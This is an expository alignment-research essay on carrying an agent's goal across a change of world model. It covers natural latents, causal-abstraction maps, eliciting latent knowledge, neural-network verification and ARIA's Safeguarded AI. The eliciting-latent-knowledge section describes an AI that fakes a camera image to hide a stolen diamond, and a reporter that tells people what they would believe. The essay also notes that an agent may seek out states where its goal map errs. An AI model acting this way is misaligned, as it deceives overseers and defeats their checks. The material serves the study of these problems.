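*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one model's hidden quantities can be translated into another's. Suppose that two models give the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two separate portions of a gas. Each model has a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once it is known. The old model's latent is guaranteed to be a function of any such new model's latent if and only if the old latent can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Temperature roughly qualifies, because it can be worked out from either portion of the gas and nothing else connects the details of the two. The "only if" half holds because the new model may use X₁ itself or X₂ itself as its latent, so the old latent has to be a function of each. If the conditions hold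 only approximately, the new latent still leaves little uncertainty about the old one. For a goal about such a quantity, φ therefore exists, although the theorem does not show how to compute it from a network's activations. The theorem is also limited in an ontological crisis, because it requires the two models to make the same predictions. If an agent changed models because its predictions failed, the guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old model was already predicting correctly.

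### Learned homomorphisms and the missing reward

Language models and embeddings lack the actions that move the world from state to state in de Blanc's models. Reinforcement learning researchers do train maps that preserve the effects of actions. To learn an MDP homomorphism, they train an encoder, a network that turns each state of the environment into a point in an abstract space, together with a model of how actions move those points. Training penalises the gap between the encoded next state and the abstract model's prediction of it, and the gap between the real reward and the reward predicted from the abstract state. The first penalty alone would not be enough, because an encoder could bring it to zero by sending every state to the same point. The second penalty rules this out if some states give more reward than others.

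This recipe does not suit an agent in an ontological crisis, because it learns the abstract model along with the encoder, whereas the agent's old model is already fixed. It also needs the reward in the detailed environment as training data, but the agent lacks that reward. A designer could instead freeze the old model, just as distributed alignment search freezes its algorithm, and train only the encoder. The training signal would be the shared actions and sensor readings instead of the reward. This would be de Blanc's method with a neural network in place of the table of 40 numbers.

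None of the studies described here tests whether a goal can be carried from a mistaken world model to its replacement. They give good reason to expect many concepts to transfer between models of similar size and training, often through a map as simple as a matrix. But the paired models differed in size, developer or stage of training, and in no pair did the second model replace the first because the first was wrong about the world. The experimenters also read concepts or steered answers, and did not give an agent a translated goal to pursue. This matters because an agent pursuing U∘φ tends to seek out states that errors in φ make look better than they are.

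A direct test would start with an agent whose goal refers to the activations of its first model. The experimenters would replace that model with one trained on observations the first predicted incorrectly, fit φ without using the goal, and let the agent act on U∘φ. They would then compare its behaviour with what the designers wanted, especially in states that only the second model can distinguish.

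## Can a map that fits still be the wrong one?

The searches described so far judge φ by how well it fits. De Blanc's formula compares steps and sensor readings, and distributed alignment search counts how often swapping activations has the predicted effect. But several maps can fit equally well and still give the agent different goals.

### A colour that no sensor detects

Suppose each state in an agent's old model has a location and a colour, red or green. The colour never changes and never affects a sensor. The designers want the agent to end in a red state. The agent then adopts a model learned from data, which has more locations. This model also has a hidden property that never changes, with two values labelled only 0 and 1.

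φ can send 0 to red and 1 to green, or the other way round. De Blanc's formula gives both maps exactly the same total, because the old model's transition and output matrices stay the same when the two colours trade places. Both maps also keep the visible parts and match every step, so if the old model lets runs start in either colour, they meet the step-by-step conditions for a refinement mapping. Yet under one of them "end in a red state" becomes "end in a green state". Refinement would even accept a map that sends both values to red, under which the agent has already succeeded.

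De Blanc required φ to ignore the names of states. In this example, that guarantees that the two maps tie, so his program would return whichever one its random starting matrices led to. A blend of the two, like the one the program found for the corridor, would score worse, because going through the old model and back would lose information about the colour.

The mistake does no harm as long as no action changes the colour. So add a switch that turns red to green and green to red, again without affecting any sensor. The swapped map still fits as well as the other. Suppose that value 0 is in fact red, and that the new model gives it probability 0.9 at the start. With the right map, the agent leaves the switch alone and ends in red with probability 0.9. With the swapped map, it flips the switch once and ends in red with probability 0.1. (If the new model gave each value probability one half,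 the swap would cost nothing, since the agent would end in red half the time whatever it did.)

If the old model also gave red a probability of 0.9 at the start, the designers could pick the right map by comparing starting probabilities, although de Blanc's formula doesn't use them. Otherwise they need a label. One label is enough with his formula, because it penalises maps that merge the two values, and matching the steps carries the label to every location. An unchanging hidden property with five possible values has 5! = 120 equally good maps and needs four labels. But someone has to be able to see the colour to label it. The colour stands for anything people care about that the agent's sensors miss, such as whether a sealed crate holds an original painting or a perfect copy.

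### Any algorithm in any network

The swapped map is at least simple. If φ can be as complicated as the searcher likes, much worse maps also fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied this for causal abstraction, where a simple algorithm describes a network if interventions on matching parts have matching effects. Researchers usually look for the match with a linear map, such as a rotation of a layer's activations, but the definition doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task perfectly describes any network, given five assumptions:

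1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm: one neuron for each variable, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
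5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for modern networks. They prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers, the usual design of language models, when the weights are random and one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough function can compute the value an algorithm's variable would have for that input and write it into one of the rearranged neurons. A spare neuron keeps everything else that later layers will need. The tester then replaces the variable's value with one from another input. This can produce a combination that no input leads to, which the inverse of the map has to turn back into activations. The map can be defined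 to return activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

In this construction, the map itself performs all the computation that the algorithm describes. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited set of examples, but their experiments address that question.

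Sutter and colleagues first repeated a task from the original work on distributed alignment search, in which a small network sees four objects in two pairs and has to decide whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps after which network and algorithm agree) fell sharply by the third layer, as it had in the original work. With a more flexible map, itself a small invertible neural network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The conclusion that the early layers hold the two comparisons therefore depends on the choice of a linear map. The flexible map also reached more than 80 percent on untrained networks with random weights. For the algorithm that stores only the first object, accuracy stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map, although by the theorem a perfect one exists. Sutter and colleagues suspect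 that their flexible map was still too small.

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second name. After training, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters could do the task. But the flexible map reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task, though less accurately than before training.

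The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A linear map came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

An agent that searches over flexible maps could find one that seems to translate "diamond" into a network that has never learned about diamonds. U∘φ would assign a number to every state, but all the knowledge of diamonds behind that number would be in φ.

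### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the same difficulty in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them). By his argument, a rock runs every program, and he used this to challenge the theory that having a mind consists in running the right program.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If the seven minutes are divided into seven stretches, A can stand for the rock's physical states in the first, third, fifth and seventh, and B for those in the others. The rock then goes through ABABABA,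 as the automaton requires, and the same method works for any other sequence.

Chalmers replied that this map matches only the run that actually occurred. To implement an automaton, a system must also make the right transitions in situations that did not arise. If it were in a state that maps to A, it would have to move to one that maps to B, however it had got there. The rock might not do this, because a slightly different breeze could have sent it into a state outside both groups. The map also doesn't cover states of the automaton that the run never visited.

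The methods for finding φ already include this requirement. A refinement mapping covers every step the system could take, and an interchange intervention tests what would have happened if one value had been different. The requirement excludes many maps when the models are small and explicit. In the corridor, the conditions on visible parts, starting states and steps left only two exact maps.

But Chalmers also found that simple devices can meet his own requirement. Suppose a system has a clock, which ticks reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting stands for a different starting state of the automaton, and the clock counts the steps. The map can then match each combination of dial setting and clock state to the state the automaton would be in after that many steps, so it is correct for every starting state the dial could have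 been set to. For automata that take inputs, the system also needs a memory that records every input. With a memory and a dial, a system implements every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs. In Chalmers's example, a device that always prints 0 then implements a machine that tests whether each number is prime and prints 0 either way, even though the primality testing happens only in the map.

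The proof by Sutter and colleagues seems to us to rest on the same idea. A layer that never loses information about its input is a complete memory of that input, so a map can compute any function of the input from it.

Chalmers's remedy was to describe minds with automata whose states have many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must be able to vary independently. Few systems have the right structure for a complicated automaton of this kind. The equivalent rule for a neural network would give each variable its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues dropped that rule because networks often spread a variable over many neurons. If φ can rearrange the activations before they are matched to variables, the separate parts need to exist only in φ's output, and the rule excludes very little.

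Chalmers's reply therefore helps against maps that fit only a record of the past, but not against maps that do the network's computation themselves. It also doesn't help with the hidden colour, where both maps are right about every "what if". Shagrir, another philosopher, has written about cases in which one system implements several automata at once, and has examined whether any theory of implementation can avoid them. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) argues against Chalmers. It drops Putnam's strong conclusion but defends the claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. Whatever this implies for minds, an agent's φ has to be right about situations that do not arise, because choosing an action means comparing it with the actions not taken.

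### The translator and the simulator

A labelled example can settle the colour, but people supply the labels, and their beliefs about a situation may be wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) builds a research problem around this possibility. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the report, and its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

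In their example, an AI controls the machinery of a vault that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes a camera's view and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans whose videos they like. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form. So the designers train a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

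Christiano and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the predictor and the human each use a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The designers want the reporter to be the direct translator, which finds the diamond among the points and gives the matching human value. The direct translator is φ applied to the states of a trained model.

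Another reporter, the human simulator, takes only the video and the plan from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. In the training examples people can tell what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. When the AI finds a plan that would fool a person, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the examples ever make a mistake, the simulator fits the data better, because it makes the same mistake.

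One response is to collect examples that would fool an observer, and Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to do it. One person could operate the vault, try to deceive another, perhaps through a software flaw the observer did not think of, and then label what really happened. A better simulator would still answer correctly on these examples, because it can check every flaw that a person could have thought of. AI assistants could teach the operator new science, but the training process may learn facts about the world more easily than anyone can explain them to people, and a simulator of the best-informed people would still miss tampering that relied on those facts. Finally, people could adopt whichever model predicts best, but that model may not contain a diamond at all, which brings back the original problem.

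The hidden colour makes no difference to anything the agent could observe, so no fact inside the agent's models favours one map over another. In the vault, however, the predictor's state shows that the diamond is gone, and the only problem is that the training data don't reward the reporter that outputs this. The vault case therefore looks more tractable to us, since the right answer exists somewhere in the network.

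### What human ratings leave open

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* calculates how much of a person's goal their feedback leaves undetermined. It assumes that a person values behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or valid. Let R list how much the person likes each feature. A matrix Λ holds the true strength of each feature in each possible behaviour, so Λ(R) gives the true value of every behaviour. A matrix E holds the strength that the person believes each feature to have in each thing they see, so E(R) gives their ratings. V is the set of lists R that the designers consider possible. (The paper takes V to be a linear space, so sums of its members also belong to it.)

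Suppose the designers know E, Λ and all the ratings. Some list R′ in V may satisfy E(R′) = 0, which means that it has no effect on any rating. Then R and R + R′ produce the same ratings, although they may value behaviour differently. The set of all lists with E(R′) = 0 is the kernel of E, written ker E, so the ratings determine the true values up to

Λ(ker E ∩ V).

This ambiguity disappears exactly when every list in V that leaves the ratings unchanged also leaves the true values unchanged. This holds whenever the feature strengths of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the strengths the person attributed to the things they saw.

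In one of the paper's examples, a person rates four pieces of code. The table shows how strongly the person believes each feature is present.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Block 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Block 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Block 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Block 4 contains a vulnerability, but the person missed it. Because the vulnerability column is all zeros, the ratings fit a person who likes vulnerabilities as well as one who dislikes them. If the person also rates a fifth block and notices its vulnerability, the ambiguity disappears, even though they are still wrong about block 4. The designers can allow for that mistake because they know what the person believed about each block.

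Another of the paper's examples works like the hidden colour. A robot hand and a button each occupy a square of a 2 × 2 grid. The hand can move or press, and the true goal is to press when it is on the button. A person watches three steps from below, so they can tell left from right but not top from bottom, and they see presses but not the commands to move. Two states with the hand and the button in neighbouring squares can be top-to-bottom mirror images of each other. If we add a reward of 1 for pressing in one of these states and −1 for pressing in the other, the two amounts cancel in every rating, because every behaviour has a mirror image that looks the same from below and the person considers both equally likely. The feedback therefore cannot rule out an agent that prefers to press the square next to the button in one of the two states.

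The paper removes the ambiguity by assuming that the person doesn't care which way up the scene is and rewards only presses. Three videos are then enough. The first shows three presses with the hand and the button in different columns throughout. This is possible only if they are at opposite corners, so the video's rating gives the reward for pressing in that position. The second video gives the reward for pressing when they are on neighbouring squares, and the third when they are on the same square.

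The assumption that mirrored states are equally good suits this goal but would not suit the goal of ending in a red state. It treats the hidden difference between those states as unimportant, but that difference was all the designers who wanted red cared about.

The same paper defines a linear ontology translation as a matrix that computes the human's features from the AI's, both for what is true and for what the human believes. Like φ, it maps the richer model to the simpler one. If this matrix exists, the designers don't need to find it. They can fit a reward directly to the AI's features, using the ratings as data, provided that the ambiguity vanishes for those features too. That condition is harder to meet, because richer features leave at least as much ambiguity as the human's. The method also needs a second version of the AI that perceives things as the human does. The paper suggests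 prompting a model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable copy, and calls this the most speculative part of its proposal. In effect, the method builds the human simulator on purpose and uses it to interpret the ratings, while the full model evaluates the behaviour.

### Linear maps, simple maps and new inputs

The usual way to exclude bad maps is to allow only linear ones. The Pythia results support this restriction, since the linear map fitted well only once the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to agree, but say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of a task. Some concepts also appear not to have a linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged on a circle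 and numbers on a helix.

A designer could instead allow any map but penalise complicated ones. Researchers who train probes argued for years about how much complexity to allow in a probe. They tested how much a probe could memorise, plotted accuracy against complexity, and measured how short a description of the probe could be. According to Sutter and colleagues, the researchers never settled the question. We doubt that it has a general answer, because choosing the right limit requires knowing how complicated the correct map is.

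In the vault, the penalty might even favour the wrong map, because finding a diamond among a huge number of detailed variables may take more computation than guessing what a person would think of a video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a related idea, rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then describes that situation. Its answers vary with the internal state but are no more honest than the human simulator's, and when the human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator, this reporter is too.

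Testing on new inputs looks more promising to us. The flexible maps passed when the new sentences used the same names as the training sentences, but they failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on sentences with new names. A map that does the network's work has to learn that work from examples, which becomes apparent on inputs unlike those examples. A designer could choose test inputs that differ from the training inputs in the way an agent's future states are expected to differ from its past ones.

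However, the colour swap is linear, as simple as the correct map, and works on every new input, so none of the three remedies excludes it. The human simulator also passes every test on new inputs for which people know the answer. Each remedy is a guess about what a correct map looks like, and researchers currently choose among them by judging whether the result seems right.

### Why verifiers can use any map that works

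A verifier who finds two refinement mappings from a program to its design can use either. Both prove that the design allows every visible behaviour of the program, and that theorem doesn't mention the mapping. If the design of a signalling system had a hidden colour variable, one verifier might map the program's 0 to red and another might map it to green, and both would have proved the same thing about the trains.

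The choice of f matters only if the property refers to something internal, such as the train positions that f computes from axle counts. If f assigned the trains to the wrong places, the proof could still pass while the real trains collided. Engineers guard against this by making the things they care about visible in the specification. They also use what they know about axle counters to interpret the visible values, just as a rule for reading bits gives meaning to Abadi and Lamport's register.

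For an agent, the visible part is its sensor readings, but its designers usually care about something else. In the vault, they care about the diamond, and the agent sees a camera image. Suppose the designers' model has no state in which the camera shows a diamond that isn't there. A refinement mapping must leave the visible part unchanged. So when the agent steals the diamond and fakes the picture, the mapping has to send the resulting state to one in which the diamond is safe, because only those states have that picture. The check would therefore reject the direct translator's answer and accept the human simulator's.

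## Could the map be proved correct for a neural network?

Even if the designers have chosen a φ that assigns the right old state to each new one, they would still want a proof that it works at every step the agent could take, because an agent that pursues its goal by searching could find states where φ fails despite doing well on average in tests. The seL4 team had such a proof for its kernel, but a team that wants one for a trained agent starts with much less.

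| What a proof needs | seL4 | A trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| A written old model | The abstract specification | Spread through the old network's weights |
| A written new model | The C code and a mathematical account of C | Spread through the new network's weights |
| A goal stated in the old model | Properties written in logic | Not written anywhere |
| A map | The team wrote it | A search has to find it |
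| A description of the reachable states | Invariants that the team proved | Unknown |

The weights define exactly what the network computes, so in one sense the models are written down, but we lack a description of that computation as states and steps. The goal is harder to supply, because a proof needs a formula and what the agent seems to want is a pattern in its behaviour. Designers could write down a goal themselves, but a proof would then cover that goal, which may not be the one the agent pursues.

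### The step condition as a comparison of two networks

Suppose that a team has filled these gaps, that the old and new models are networks that compute the next state, and that φ is a matrix or another network. The verifier can then compute a state of the old model from a state of the new model in two ways. It can take a step in the new model and then apply φ, or apply φ and then take a step in the old model. Each computation is a single larger network, so checking the step condition means checking that the two networks agree on every reachable state.

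A small example shows how such a check works. The old model stores one room temperature t. When the room is below 20 degrees, a heater makes up a tenth of the shortfall at each step:

t′ = t + 0.1 · ReLU(20 − t).

ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The new model stores the temperatures l and r of the left and right halves. The heater and its thermostat are on the left, and the halves exchange heat:

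l′ = l − 0.2(l − r) + 0.2 · ReLU(20 − l)

r′ = r + 0.2(l − r).

Let φ return the average, (l + r)/2. The exchange of heat cancels out in the average, so the new model raises the average by 0.1 · ReLU(20 − l), while the old model predicts a rise of 0.1 · ReLU(20 − (l + r)/2). Each ReLU is either on or off, which gives four cases. If both are on, the two predictions differ by 0.05 · |l − r|. If only one is on, they differ by at most that much. If both are off, they agree.

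The verifier also needs an invariant, which here is that the left half is at least 12 degrees and the halves differ by at most 4. Every step from a state that satisfies the invariant leads to another state that does. In the worst case, with the left half at 12 and the right at 8, the next difference is 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 8, which is exactly 4. In these states, the two predictions never differ by more than 0.2 degrees. The proof therefore limits φ's error at every reachable state, as the bounds on approximate simulation require, although φ is not an exact refinement mapping.

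### How hard the check is in general

Two ReLUs gave four cases, and n ReLUs can give 2ⁿ. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains that each case is easy because guessing which ReLUs are on leaves a linear problem, which a computer can solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of possible guesses, which is more than 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs.

Finding an input that breaks a property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the proof is already this hard in the worst case for a network with one hidden layer and one output.

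Comparing two networks is slightly easier, but only if they have one hidden layer. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses the fact that two networks compute the same function exactly when their difference, which is also a network, is zero everywhere. A computer can check this quickly with one hidden layer, but the problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two up. The second layer matters because a network's output f never exceeds a limit c exactly when ReLU(f − c) is zero everywhere, and computing ReLU(f − c) takes one more layer.

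A map between trained models would never be exact, and proving it correct within a tolerance is still hard. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two networks' outputs stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) repairs a gap in that proof and considers a looser condition, that both networks rank the same answer first. This condition needed separate treatment because a violation requires one score to be strictly higher than another.

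Some cases are tractable. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a fast equivalence test for three-layer networks that have a restricted "bottleneck" shape and generic weights, meaning weights free of special coincidences. If either restriction is dropped, the problem is coNP-hard again. All of these hardness results are worst-case, so they do not rule out a quick proof for a particular pair of networks, and in practice tools find many such proofs.

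### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares these tools every year. In July 2026, thirteen of them attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The average time limit was a little over two minutes, on a rented machine with one graphics processor.

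The leading tools usually compute an upper and a lower limit for each neuron and carry these limits through the layers, instead of checking the on-off combinations one by one. If the limits on the output rule out a violation, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem in two, for example by fixing one ReLU as on in one half and off in the other, and tries again on each half.

| Network | Parameters | Input numbers that vary | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
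|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | about 27 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
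| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days, and α,β-CROWN now solves most of them in a few seconds or less. But a proof about a large network can cover very little. Each VGG-16 proof concerns one photograph and small changes to its pixels, so the 18 proofs don't cover any other photograph. The small vision transformers were harder to verify, though they have about a two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16. The larger Gemma model in the stitching experiments has 9 billion parameters, about 65 times as many as VGG-16.

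The first two rows of the table come closest to a refinement proof, because they concern how a system changes from step to step. In the safety-certificate problems, each network combines the system's dynamics, a controller and a certificate that marks out a safe region. The tool has to show, over the whole state space, that the region contains no unsafe state and that no step leaves it. Such a region is an invariant of the kind the two-halves room needed. In the quadrotor problems, the dynamics are themselves a small neural network, trained to imitate the physics of a drone moving in two dimensions. A proof about that network is a proof about a learned world model, and it applies to a real drone only as far as the network imitates the physics accurately.

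In another of the competition's test sets, the task is to verify whether six image classifiers, all trained to make verification succeed, give the same answer when their input changes slightly. Before the competition, the researcher who proposed the test set ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 such problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 ran out of time. For the competition he chose 60 that ranged from easy to unsolved, and the winner solved 38.

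The tools also make mistakes. The organisers penalise a tool for a wrong answer or an invalid counterexample. They penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 94 times, and α,β-CROWN, which won, once. α,β-CROWN's penalty came on a set of problems whose designers had hidden counterexamples where ordinary searches rarely find them. Such tests matter because the correct answer to most other problems is unknown, so a tool that wrongly reports a proof is caught only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems. Those results may be right, but errors would be hard to detect because the designers of that set had already removed the images with easy counterexamples. The designers warn that the set may not expose unsound tools.

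seL4 had a stronger safeguard, since a separate program checked every step of its proof. The competition does not yet require tools to produce a proof that something else can check, although the organisers name this as a longer-term goal. There is also a gap between the mathematics and the machine. Many verifiers treat a network's sums as exact, while the computer that runs it rounds them. The organisers settle borderline cases by fixing one version of the software, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible without making them independent of the implementation.

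### Keeping a proof when the network changes

A proof about a network may no longer hold after the network is updated. If the update is small, a verifier can save time by reusing the splits from the old proof. It still has to recheck every piece with the new weights, but most pieces usually need no further work. A retrained network may need quite different splits.

An update can make a true property of a network harder to prove even if it leaves the network's function unchanged. ReluSplitter, a program that supplied one of the competition's test sets, rewrites a network without changing its outputs. It replaces neurons that are always on or always off with neurons that can switch between the two, so a verifier has more cases to consider. The tutorial on ontology identification predicted that an agent would reorganise its internal representation just to save computing power, and that could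 make proofs harder in the same way.

Comparing the two networks directly can be much faster than verifying the new one from scratch. A tool called VeryDiff tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer, so neurons that behave alike in both nearly cancel out. On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, some of them pruned to remove unneeded weights, its median speed was more than 300 times that of α,β-CROWN. The competition has also begun to include properties that involve several networks at once. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems in a new set called "isomorphic ACAS Xu", within about 100 seconds each, although the organisers had not yet received a description of what these problems compare.

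These methods suit a network that has been compressed or lightly retrained. An agent in an ontological crisis has a new set of states, so there is no neuron-by-neuron difference to follow. The nearest work on that case comes from control engineering. Alireza Nadali, Ashutosh Trivedi, Majid Zamani and colleagues train neural networks to represent an approximate simulation relation between two physical systems, so that engineers can take a controller they have proved correct for one system, the source, and use it on the other, the target.

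The method trains a function that scores how well a state of the source matches a state of the target, and a rule that picks the target's input from the two current states and the source's input. Training penalises any sampled pair of states that matches now but would drift apart after one step. If the outputs of the two systems stay close, properties of the source hold for the target with a margin, whatever the original controller was designed to do.

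Samples alone do not prove anything about the states in between, so the method adds a validity condition based on limiting how fast the learned functions can change. Suppose the requirement holds with a margin of 0.1 at every sampled point, and the quantity being checked can change by at most 5 for each unit of distance. The requirement then holds everywhere within 0.02 of a sampled point. If every point in the region is that close to a sample, training has produced a proof and no separate verifier is needed.

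The method's drawback is the number of samples it needs. The demonstrations involve a vehicle and a double inverted pendulum, which is two rods balanced end to end, with a state of four numbers (two angles and two speeds). The relation takes both systems' states as input, so pairing that pendulum with a system that has only two state variables gives six dimensions. A grid with 100 points along each dimension would have 10¹² points. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, too many for any grid to cover.

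This work shows that a relation between two systems can be learned and certified together, and that the relation can be used to transfer a guarantee from one system to the other. But it relies on physical quantities, such as position or angle, that mean the same thing in both systems. A designer has no such quantities for the hidden colour, or for a diamond behind a faked camera image.

### Keeping the world model explicit

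The alternative is to write a world model separately instead of trying to read one out of the network. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

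The guarantee in this design does not depend on the AI's own ontology. A neural network may control a power grid using any internal concepts, because the verifier checks what its outputs would do in the explicit model. If engineers replace that model with a better one, they will have both versions and the specification in writing, so they can write φ and check it in the ordinary way, one component at a time if the model is built from components. This supplies every entry that was missing from the table for a trained agent.

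The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea. Its original design combined scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme's current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), describes a common mathematical language in which engineers could express and combine many kinds of models, from electronic circuits to epidemics. The models could contain random events and choices with no known probabilities, like the open choices that cause problems for secrecy and expected payoffs.

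A specification in this language might cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The evidence would often be a neural certificate. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls at every step, so the system must settle down. Finding such a function is hard, but checking one is much easier, so the AI can do the search without having to be trusted. A shared database would store models, specifications and certificates together and accept a change only with its proof. It would also keep old versions, providing the record needed for "rewind and rescue".

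The programme changed course before it had demonstrated this on a large scale. By May 2026 it had cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved £18 million into tools, on the grounds that general AI models were improving faster than expected. It also dropped a planned second round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists as one reason that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that risky general-purpose AI might not become openly available. Ammann, the programme's director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now works mainly on verifying software that AI writes, which is useful in its own right but further from the problem of an agent whose view of the world changes. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

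Several objections would apply even if the programme had kept its first plan. Someone has to write the model, which may be feasible for a warehouse or a power grid. But for an agent that talks to people and acts on the open internet, a model that could predict harm would have to include human behaviour. Such a model would probably have to be learned, which brings back the problem of an unreadable network. A proof would also cover only what the model represents. This is true of seL4's secrecy proof too, but seL4's designers knew what they had left out.

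Ammann concedes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to inspect. The programme plans tools to bring out edge cases and hidden assumptions, and monitors to check whether new observations fit the model. Such a monitor could show a team that its model is wrong, but the thesis gives no rule for what a specification should mean after that. If the people maintaining the explicit model discover neutrons, they must decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, just as the agent's designers would have had to. The advantage is that they decide openly, before anything acts on the decision.

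### Proof or sampling

A team that cannot prove a step condition can still test it. If it checks N randomly chosen states and finds no violations, it can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 in N such states violate the condition. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, so it also applies to language models.

SobolBox, an entry in the competition, shows how well sampling can do. It treats a network as a black box, evaluates it at carefully spread points, and then searches near the highest and lowest outputs. Its author describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". It made 204 such claims that no other tool contradicted, including 115 on ACAS Xu. It made errors on a set of 21 problems about networks that generate images of a road. Three other tools each found 12 counterexamples there, while SobolBox found 10 and received penalties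 on two problems, probably the two it missed. An error rate of about 1 percent is respectable, but a sampling tool can't show which of its answers are wrong.

The figure of three in a million applies to states drawn the way the testers drew them, but an agent that maximises the carried-over goal, U∘φ, may seek out the few states that φ makes look better than they are. Sampling therefore supports relying on the map for an agent whose choices stay close to the tested distribution, such as a quantilizer, or for a "never" goal in a system that does not search hard. It can also justify rejecting a map, because one confirmed counterexample is conclusive.

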